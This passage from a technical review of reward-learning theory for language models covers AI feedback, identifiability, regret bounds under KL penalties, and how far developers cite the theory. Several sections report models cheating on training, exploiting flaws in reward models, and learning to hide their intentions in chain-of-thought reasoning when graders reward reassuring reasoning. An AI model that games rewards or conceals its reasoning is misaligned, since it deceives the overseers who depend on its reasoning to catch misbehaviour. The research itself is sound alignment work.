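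With a less biased judge, the result would be reversed, because the cheap labels would remove the noise and leave the right answer. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a Google paper, found that AI feedback can be a good substitute for human feedback. People preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. The study covered familiar tasks on which the judge was competent, so it does not show what happens when a judge must assess work it could not have done itself.

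A single AI judge also has a single set of preferences. Using it for every label makes the data consistent, but that consistency does not mean that users agree. A developer who replaces many labellers with one judge loses the disagreements between them that would have revealed the problem.

### Keeping the reasoning hidden from graders

An AI judge can read a much longer record than a labeller can, which might seem to solve partial observability. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, would be especially informative. According to OpenAI, reasoning models often explicitly write in their chain of thought that they intend to cheat, and another language model can detect these statements.

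OpenAI nonetheless recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The recommendation is part of the early guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It covers frontier training, and some OpenAI graders may not yet follow it. OpenAI's reason, from its 2025 experiments, is that rewarding a model for acceptable-looking reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

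The partial-observability model can accommodate this. The language model controls its chain of thought, just as it controls the log in the software example. If a grader rewards reassuring reasoning, training favours such reasoning whether or not the behaviour behind it improves. The same applies to anything else the grader sees, so showing it more is not always an improvement. Reasoning that has no effect on the reward faces no such direct pressure, so a separate monitor can still learn from it. But a grader that doesn't see the reasoning is less informed and may reward a hack that the reasoning would have exposed.

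### Which reasons came first

Judging by the reasons developers gave, Constitutional AI, rule-based rewards, rubrics, generative reward models and verifiable rewards are all cases of *parallel development*. *Constitutional AI* appeared a year before the paper on hidden context and fourteen months before the one on partial observability, and GPT-4's rule-based rewards also preceded both papers. Mechanical checks, such as unit tests, are older than preference training itself.

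Rubrics spread after the theory appeared, so it could have influenced their use, but their advocates were trying to solve a different problem. Lv and colleagues wanted a reward for tasks without checkable answers and a cheaper source of criteria than having experts write a new list for every query. DeepSeek moved away from learned rewards because it saw models exploit them. OpenAI's advice on hiding the chain of thought came after the theorem on deceptive inflation, but OpenAI based that advice on its own experiments.

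Anthropic's wish to "scale supervision" comes closest to a theoretical motive. It reflects an old concern in AI safety about how people could oversee systems that match or exceed human abilities, and that concern shaped a method in commercial use. But the concern is about the limits of human supervision in general and does not depend on any of the four families of theorems.

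## Do the theory's assumptions hold for language models?

The theorems about learned rewards rest on idealised assumptions, whether the scores come from human labellers, AI judges or programs. If language models depart too far from those assumptions, developers had good reason to ignore the theorems. The table lists six common assumptions, though not every theorem needs all of them.

| Assumption | In the single-turn setting | Effect on the theorems |
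|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | Holds if responses have a maximum length | None |
| Unlimited data on every pair | Fails | Too optimistic about what labels reveal |
| Independently adjustable rewards | Fails for neural reward models | Too pessimistic about ambiguity, too optimistic about how far errors spread |
| Judgements of whole trajectories | Holds, because the response is the trajectory | None here, but too optimistic for long tasks |
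| One fixed environment | Holds for the text, although prompts change | Makes the theorem on changed environments irrelevant |
| A fully optimised policy | Fails | Often too pessimistic about exploited errors, too optimistic about finding good responses |

Language models have a very large but finite number of states, so the theorems still apply. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, note that a model's vocabulary often exceeds 50,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens. No developer can compare every pair even once, so the guarantees about what comparisons reveal are too optimistic. The ambiguities remain, because comparisons on 33,000 prompts can't settle a question that unlimited comparisons leave open.

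A neural reward model cannot set each score independently, because its scores all depend on the same weights. Skalse and colleagues point out that restricting the set of possible rewards can only reduce ambiguity. For example, if a reward depended only on accuracy and politeness, a developer would need to estimate two weights instead of a separate score for every response. The restriction helps only if the true reward has that form. Shared weights also spread mistakes. If labellers overrate bullet points in answers about history, a neural reward model may overrate them in answers about chemistry too. If each response had its own score in a table, the error would affect only the answers they judged.

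### Appending a token has one possible result

Much of the ambiguity in the general theory comes from actions with several possible results. Suppose an agent can run a command that works half the time. A success is worth 3 and a failure −1, so running the command is worth 1 on average. Swapping the two values leaves the average unchanged. The agent decides whether to run the command based only on the average, so its decisions fit both rewards equally well. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, after their symbol for the next state.

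Text generation removes the freedom to change the rewards for an action's possible results while keeping their average fixed, because each action has only one possible result. Appending "cat" to "the" always produces "the cat", so the average is the reward for that result. Only the rewards for impossible transitions, such as appending "cat" and getting "dog", can still vary, and these never affect a score. The same is true if the whole response is treated as one action, because the episode then always ends. With unlimited comparisons, the only remaining ambiguity would be a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, which does not affect KL-penalised training.

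### Using a reward in a changed environment

Uncertain results cause more trouble when a developer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another. Suppose the command works 90% of the time on users' computers. Running it is then worth 2.6 on average with the true values, but −0.6 with the swapped ones. If doing nothing is worth 0, an agent should run the command under the true reward but not under the swapped one, even though both rewards fit the training data.

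Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that this error has no limit. For every action whose results have different probabilities in the two environments, one can choose any average reward at all. Some reward function will fit the training data perfectly and have exactly those averages in the new environment. The proof solves two equations for each action. To make the command worth −100 on users' computers, for example, let $a$ be the value of a success and $b$ the value of a failure:

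$$0.5a + 0.5b = 1, \qquad 0.9a + 0.1b = -100$$

The solution is $a = -125.25$ and $b = 127.25$.

The theorem applies to any data that depend only on the average value of each action, such as demonstrations by people who choose optimally or follow the Boltzmann formula. It does not apply to ordinary comparisons of trajectories. A labeller who compares runs where the command worked with runs where it failed reveals that a success is better by 4, which rules out the swapped values. These comparisons do not rule out potential shaping, but potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

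When a reward is learned from comparisons, the dangerous ambiguity is in the rewards for transitions that could not occur in training. If a command can never delete a user's files in the training environment, the comparisons contain no information about how bad deletion is, and a tabular reward could give it any value. A neural reward model would score deletion based on its pretraining. That score may be sensible, but the comparisons do not guarantee it.

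A new version of a chatbot has a different policy for choosing tokens, but the environment in this sense is unchanged, because appending a token works as before. The reward model may still misjudge the new version's responses, but the cause would be limited data, not the ambiguity in Theorem 4.2.

### Tools, users and long tasks

Transitions become uncertain again when a model talks to users or operates tools. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) note that the next state in a conversation depends on how the person replies, and they exclude conversations from their experiments to keep the analysis precise. They add that training over several turns could easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in earlier high-profile successes of reinforcement learning.

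Consider an agent that updates a shop's payment software. It can release the update immediately or test it first. A working release is worth 1 and a broken one is worth −10. Testing subtracts 0.3 and lets the agent fix every fault before release. Untested releases break the software 2% of the time in the developer's sandbox and 20% of the time in the real shop.

| Environment | Average value of releasing at once | Average value of testing first |
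|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Real shop | −1.20 | 0.70 |

Scores for outcomes can carry over to an environment with different probabilities, but scores for actions may not. Suppose a reward model reads the full record, including whether payments still work, and has learned the correct value of each outcome. The developer can reuse it in a sandbox with more realistic faults, where it will favour testing. A second reward model, which reads only the agent's commands and has learned their average values in the first sandbox, will still favour an immediate release, because its scores of 0.78 and 0.70 were learned at a 2% failure rate.

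A developer can end up with the second kind of score by accident. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge behaviour by regret but the learning method assumes that they add up rewards. The method then learns approximately how far each action falls short of the best one available. In the sandbox, testing first falls short by 0.08, but in the shop it is the best action. This problem does not arise for single responses, because judging them by regret is equivalent to judging them by score.

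Even a perfect reward model would not help if the developer trained the agent only in the first sandbox. The agent would learn to release updates immediately, which is correct in that sandbox, and would do the same in the shop, where it is wrong. The assumption that people judge whole trajectories is also less likely to hold for long tasks, because a labeller may see only the final report. This makes deceptive inflation possible.

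### Scores for unfinished responses

A reward model produces a number at every token of a response, but ordinary training uses only the last one, so the earlier numbers mean little.

In the Meta paper *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains a reward model's scores at earlier tokens to predict its final score. A value function, such as PPO's value model, also predicts the final score. Nikulkov adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. One pulls each earlier score towards the final score, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token. In one test, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 in place of 8. The new reward model's score dropped sharply at the mistake, whereas the ordinary model's scores were noisy throughout.

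The change made reward models much better at judging partial responses. Given only the first half of each response, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model picked the better response 52.0% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the new version. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 88.9%. Accuracy on complete responses barely changed. The paper's abstract describes the improvement as "from 50% to 88.9%", which overstates the gain for the largest model.

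Reward-learning theory explains why comparisons do not settle whether to reward each token or only the complete response. Suppose the predicted score is 1 after the prompt, 1.5 after the first token and 0.5 after the second, and the final score is 2. The changes are 0.5, −1 and 1.5. If a developer uses these changes as token rewards, they add up to 1, the final score minus the prediction for the prompt. The same amount is subtracted for every response to that prompt, so this is potential shaping with the predictions as potentials. Comparisons of complete responses to the same prompt cannot distinguish these token rewards from a single reward at the end, and both lead to the same best policy.

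The two can still differ in how easily a model learns from them. Nikulkov used one network as both reward model and value model in PPO, which reduced peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19% without lowering the quality of the trained model. The intermediate scores also helped locate errors in mathematical reasoning, averaging 44.9 on a standard test, compared with 78.3 for a much larger model trained on labels for individual steps.

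The predicted final score for an unfinished response also depends on which model will finish it. Half a proof has a higher expected score if a strong model writes the rest. Nikulkov acknowledges this and finds that the intermediate scores only approximate the average final score.

### Low training error and high regret

Regret is the value lost by following the trained policy instead of the best one. Fluri, Lang and co-authors proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that a small enough error on the training data guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some training distributions allow high regret. They found that similar problems remain when training includes a KL penalty.

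Suppose every ordinary response is worth 0.5, and the reward model scores it correctly. One response in 10,000 from the reference model contains a flaw that makes it worthless, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The average error is only 0.0001. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective then gives these results:

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Flawed responses | Average score | True average value | Coverage coefficient |
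|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 69 |
| 0.025 | Over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100 |

A strong penalty keeps the flaw rare, but with a weak penalty and the same reward model, the responses lose almost all their value while their average score rises. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this shift exponential tilting and argues that ordinary prediction error is a poor measure of a reward model's quality, because training exponentiates the scores.

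The last column comes from a bound that Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, proved for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r^*$ the true one, and $J$ the average reward minus the KL penalty. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J_{r^*}(\pi)\big| \;\le\; C(\pi)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{train}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

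The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data. It is 1 when the two distributions match and grows when the policy favours responses that were rare in the data. In the example, the square root is 0.01, so at $\beta = 0.05$ the bound is 0.69. The gap between the average score and the true value is almost exactly this large, because all of the reward model's error is on the responses the policy has moved towards. If the reward model scored every response 0.01 too high, the gap would stay at 0.01 however far the policy moved.

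The KL penalty cancels on the left-hand side because both objectives include it, so it helps only by limiting how large $C(\pi)$ can become. For the exact solution, with the prompts unchanged, $C(\pi)$ is at most $e^{1/(2\beta)}$, which is 148 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 485 million at $\beta = 0.025$. A small enough error therefore guarantees a small gap, but with a weak penalty no real reward model could be accurate enough. To bound regret, the developer also needs training data that cover the best policy, because the reward model might otherwise score that policy too low.

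The bound can also grow by a factor of 2.6 if coding questions are 1% of the labelled prompts but 25% of the prompts users send. A developer cannot calculate the bound from preference labels, because it depends on the learned reward's error relative to the true reward. That error includes any constant added to the reward of every response to a prompt, even though such a constant is harmless.

In a second 2026 result, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues avoid reward-model error by assuming that the true rewards are available. They also assume that these rewards are weighted sums of known features. They prove that, if the training prompts cover those features well enough, an upper bound on the loss on new prompts shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, so halving the bound takes four times as many prompts.

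The bound for incomplete coverage also assumes that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. With 4,096 features, at most 4,096 responses can have linearly independent vectors, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 50,000 one-token responses alone. The bound helps explain how training on some prompts can improve responses to others, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a reward model learned from comparisons.

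Developers can update the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summaries and chatbot answers. But reweighting cannot help when a kind of response is missing from the old data. Developers then need to collect new labels, as OpenAI did during training in 2019.

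The KL penalty is a weaker remedy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but does not correct the reward. The paper also cites large training runs for reasoning that omit the penalty. The limit of $e^{1/(2\beta)}$ does not apply to these runs, so they depend more on accurate rewards.

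### Training that stops before the optimum

Theorems about optimal policies also don't cover how long training takes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that progress is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a language model usually writes. For example, one reward model might score three typical responses at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and another at 0, 0.5 and 1. The two rank the responses identically, but a simple learning algorithm would improve the language model faster with the second. Training with a more accurate reward model can therefore be slower than training with a less accurate one.

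A language model also has to write a response before it can be rewarded for it. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A 7-billion-parameter model that started with about a 3.5% chance of writing it made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that started with about a 0.5% chance never learned it. With a reward of 1 for the quotation and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution would have raised the smaller model's chance from 0.5% to 99%. Model size may explain part of the difference between the two models, but the smaller model's failure shows how far training can fall short of the optimum.

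The same limit can protect a developer from errors in the reward model. In the earlier example, a run with 1,000 samples would probably never produce the flawed response, so training could not reinforce it. But a run with 100,000 samples would produce it about ten times, even before training made it more common.

The rarity of a behaviour is less protection against a model learning it when partial steps towards it also earn a reward. Clay and colleagues report that models can learn behaviour with a negligible starting probability if the reward rises as they get closer to it. They tested this by scoring how closely the model's text resembled the quotation. A flawed reward model could lead a language model to an exploit in the same way, for example by giving a slightly higher score for each extra item in a list.

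### When an impossibility result carries over

On one view, the theory misses what matters in large networks and so gives a developer little reason to change how a neural reward model learns. Google's reward models disagreed because of limited data and different pretraining, and the theory leaves out both causes because it assumes a table of rewards and unlimited comparisons. Li and colleagues similarly object that analyses of how accurately a developer can estimate a reward ignore the benefits of the reinforcement learning that follows.

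Theorists reply that studying an easy case is a good way to find obstacles. *What is ambitious value learning?* asks whether an algorithm with infinite data and computing power could infer what people want, deliberately setting aside practical problems such as changes in the data distribution. If inference fails under those conditions, it will also fail with less data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds that its results concern behavioural models, not particular algorithms, so they still apply if a developer replaces a table with a neural network but keeps the same assumption about human choices.

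Impossibility proofs of this kind describe two situations that produce the same data but require different actions. The reply is valid as long as the harder setting still allows both situations and adds no information that distinguishes them. Such a proof still applies when data is scarcer or labels are noisier. It might no longer apply if the possible rewards are restricted, or if knowledge from pretraining or another kind of label distinguishes the situations.

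The theorem on hidden context meets both conditions if a developer has only pooled comparisons. Its two populations produce identical comparisons but have opposite average benefits. Such populations are as possible for a frontier chatbot as for a toy model, and using a larger network does not make them distinguishable. Pretraining might help by providing outside knowledge, such as how much a grant matters to a low-income student. Theorem 4.2 does not meet the first condition for single responses, because the result of appending text is certain. It can apply to an agent that learns from demonstrations and uses tools.

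Positive results do not carry over in the same way, because a proof that unlimited comparisons determine a reward does not guarantee that a limited sample will. Even a valid impossibility result shows only that bad cases exist, so a developer still needs experiments to find out how often they occur.

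## Do developers cite this theory or employ the people who wrote it?

Even a theorem that applies to language models can't change a developer's methods if nobody there knows about it. Citations are the easiest evidence of that knowledge to check. Each of the four families has a central paper: Skalse and colleagues on identifiability (March 2022), Skalse and Abate on misspecification (2023), Siththaranjan and colleagues on hidden context (December 2023), and Lang and colleagues on partial observability (February 2024).

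### Three reference lists

A missing citation is informative only if the uncited work already existed. This rules out InstructGPT, which OpenAI published at about the same time as the earliest of the four papers. Three other documents came later. Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a released product. The other two are research papers by company staff, one by Eisenstein and colleagues at Google on combining reward models, and Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024).

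| Document | Kind | Which of the four it could have cited | Which it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, July 2023 | Product report | Skalse and colleagues; Skalse and Abate | None |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, revised version | Research paper | All four | None |
| Wang and colleagues, October 2024 | Research paper | All four | None |

On preference training, Meta mostly cites earlier engineering work, such as the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues, OpenAI's summarisation paper and InstructGPT. It also cites two works by the statistician Kilem Gwet on measuring agreement between raters.

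Nvidia's paper is more revealing, because Wang and colleagues deal with problems that the theory addresses. They warn that a score from a Bradley–Terry reward model must be compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. Their best model's scores on a standard test ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. They conclude that such a model can filter training data only by relative score, and that a fixed threshold requires a model trained on ratings. This limitation follows from the free constant for each prompt, but they don't cite Skalse and colleagues for it.

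Nvidia also asked for three to five judgements of every pair, on a scale from −3 to 3, and recorded the average of the three most similar. Suppose four people slightly prefer an answer about college that leaves out grant information (−1 each), and a fifth thinks the answer that includes it is much better (3). Nvidia's method records −1 and discards the fifth vote. The theory of hidden context gives a reason to keep that vote. Wang and colleagues treat outlying votes as noise, which is reasonable if labellers are applying Nvidia's written priorities and one of them has made a mistake. For the difference between ratings and comparisons, they cite survey research from 1985 and 2000 on how to ask people about their values.

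Eisenstein and colleagues did, however, test a hypothesis from Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the identifiability paper. In March 2022, the month that paper appeared, Gleave published an experiment with Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written DeepMind's report on its Gopher model. Their ensembles of reward models had not helped, and they suspected that this was because all the members shared one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues credit them with the hypothesis and tested it by pretraining the members separately, which worked better. Gleave therefore did influence a developer's research, but through this experiment and hypothesis rather than through the theory.

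Three documents are too few to show what developers in general cite. If 30% of all developers' documents of this kind cited at least one of the four papers, three picked at random would cite none of them about a third of the time. These three also weren't picked at random, and they leave out Anthropic's papers of 2022, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 and every post-training report from 2026. The only product report among them was published too early to cite the work on hidden context or partial observability.

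### Ideas that travel with people

Preference training itself spread partly because its inventors moved on to language models. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike wrote the 2017 paper on video clips with four others, and later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Two of the others, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, co-wrote Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant. These shared authors show, even without citations, how the method reached OpenAI and Anthropic.

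The same documents show no comparable link to the theory. The four theoretical papers share no authors with InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 paper, *Llama 2* or the Llama 3 report. This is weak evidence, because only the Llama 3 report came after all four papers. The author lists also end in 2024, so they don't show whether any of the theorists has since joined a developer.

A theorist's move to a developer would show only that the developer had the chance to learn from the theory. The theorist might test models for dangerous abilities and never work on reward models. Better evidence would be a training report that the theorist co-wrote and that gives the theorem as a reason for the training method. People can also bring ideas into a company without joining it permanently. Alexander Bukharin of Georgia Tech, for example, worked on *HelpSteer2-Preference* during an internship at Nvidia.

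Theory could also reach developers through textbooks. Lambert's book on RLHF is aimed at readers with some quantitative background, and its November 2025 version has chapters on the nature of preferences, preference data, reward modelling and over-optimisation. None of its 20 chapter titles mentions identifiability, misspecification, hidden context or partial observability, though the chapters may still discuss papers on these topics. Lambert traces RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control, and writes that best practices for reward models "are not strongly established", which leaves room for theory to help. But an engineer can implement the variants listed in the reward-modelling chapter, such as a margin in the loss or a way to balance several comparisons of one prompt. A proof that two rewards are indistinguishable is harder to use unless someone turns it into a procedure. Even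 if a textbook or course taught all four papers, that would not show that practitioners who had learned the results had used them.

### What developers no longer describe

If a developer had changed its labelling because of a theorem, the change would probably appear in its description of labellers, instructions or interfaces. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a paper on disagreement between labellers, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) report that major developers "virtually stopped" describing labellers' backgrounds and training after 2022. They cite *Decoding Alignment*, for which Chalkidis (2025) searched public documents on six families of models from five companies, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, for answers to ten questions.

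| Company | Fullest description of its labellers | Later documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT (2022): about 40 contractors, with screening, ages, education and full guidelines | Nothing further |
| Anthropic | Paper on a helpful and harmless assistant (2022): recruitment, demographics, parts of the instructions | Claude 3 and Claude 4: a short statement about data-work platforms and the tasks they manage |
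| Meta | *Llama 2* (2023): tests of reading, writing and judgement on sensitive topics | Nothing further |
| Google | Gemini 1: a statement that some data work considers raters' age, gender and ethnicity | Nothing further |
| Alibaba | None | None |

Chalkidis's findings support the claim of a decline, but 2022 is too early a cut-off. In 2023, Meta described how it screened the people who wrote sample answers, but did not say whether labellers who compared responses took the same tests. In 2025, Anthropic still mentioned workers who choose between outputs. The survey also leaves out DeepSeek, which described its preference data for R1 in some detail that year.

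Secrecy could explain the decline, but Chalkidis gives more weight to other explanations. Developers now write mostly about reasoning, tools and images, and may have had nothing new to report about human feedback. They have also replaced many human labels with AI feedback, which leaves fewer labellers to describe. But Chalkidis also cites several journalists who have reported since 2023 on outsourced labelling around the world, mainly in poorer countries, and the companies' documents do not acknowledge work on that scale.

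When companies don't describe their labelling, a missing citation is weaker evidence that they didn't use the theory. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that a company used one of the theorems, and that companies never cite a theorem they did not use. If companies that used it would cite it 90% of the time, a report without a citation lowers the chance of use to 4%. If they would cite it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 26%.

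Chalkidis writes that he does not yet see established developers applying research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to respect people's differing values. He points to an apparent exception, Anthropic's principle on disability rights for Claude 3. But by his account, recent documents contain little about how developers choose objectives or collect judgements, so they would be unlikely to mention this research even if developers used it.

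Secrecy also weakens claims of influence, because showing that a theorem changed a practice requires knowing when and why the practice changed. Nvidia collected its comparisons alongside the ratings in an earlier dataset, but held them back until it had the resources for experiments to show their value. Someone who dated the practice by the later paper could mistake an independent decision for a response to a theorem published in between. The reasons for a change can be just as hard to recover. In the acknowledgements of *Llama 2*, Meta thanks a colleague for discussions about RLHF that inspired one of the figures. A conversation about a theorem could likewise shape a training method without ever appearing in a reference list.

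### How practice changed the theory

Influence in the other direction is easier to document, partly because theorists publish their motives. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues presented their results as relevant to designing and selecting data sources, but their abstract refers to reward learning in general and does not mention language models.

Language models soon became part of the theory's subject matter. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2 and jailbreaks, and Lang and colleagues were motivated partly by ChatGPT's use of the web. Both are clear cases of practice changing theory by the standard for *documented influence*.

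The KL penalty also changed the mathematics. Earlier theorems mostly concern which policy is optimal under a learned reward, but theorists who include the penalty must also consider how far training moves the model from its starting point. OpenAI used the penalty for InstructGPT in 2022. Fluri, Lang and co-authors included it in their 2024 analysis of regret, and in 2026 Tang and colleagues analysed a clipped version that limits the size of the KL estimates used in training. Both papers took their objective from methods that developers already used.

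Developers also influence research through the data they release. According to Lambert, open groups in 2023 could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, so academics often rely on companies' old comparisons. Claude is the only one of the six model families Chalkidis examined that has a public preference dataset, the roughly 160,000 comparisons Anthropic released in 2022. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this data for their main experiment.

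Those comparisons may be a poor guide to the labels developers use now. Wang and colleagues report that 70-billion-parameter reward models trained on Anthropic's data scored no more than 60% when tested on distinguishing good responses from excellent ones, where guessing would score 50%. The same kind of model trained on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. A method that works well despite noise in the older data might therefore help less with newer labels, and an experiment on public data isn't enough to determine whether a developer should adopt it.

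Nvidia first published only average ratings for HelpSteer2 and later added each person's individual judgements, which let researchers study how labellers disagree. According to Xu, Santosh and Plank, a 2025 study of HelpSteer2 and another dataset found disagreement in more than 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases purely to labelling errors. This is evidence about how often real labellers disagree for legitimate reasons, which the theorem on hidden context takes as given.
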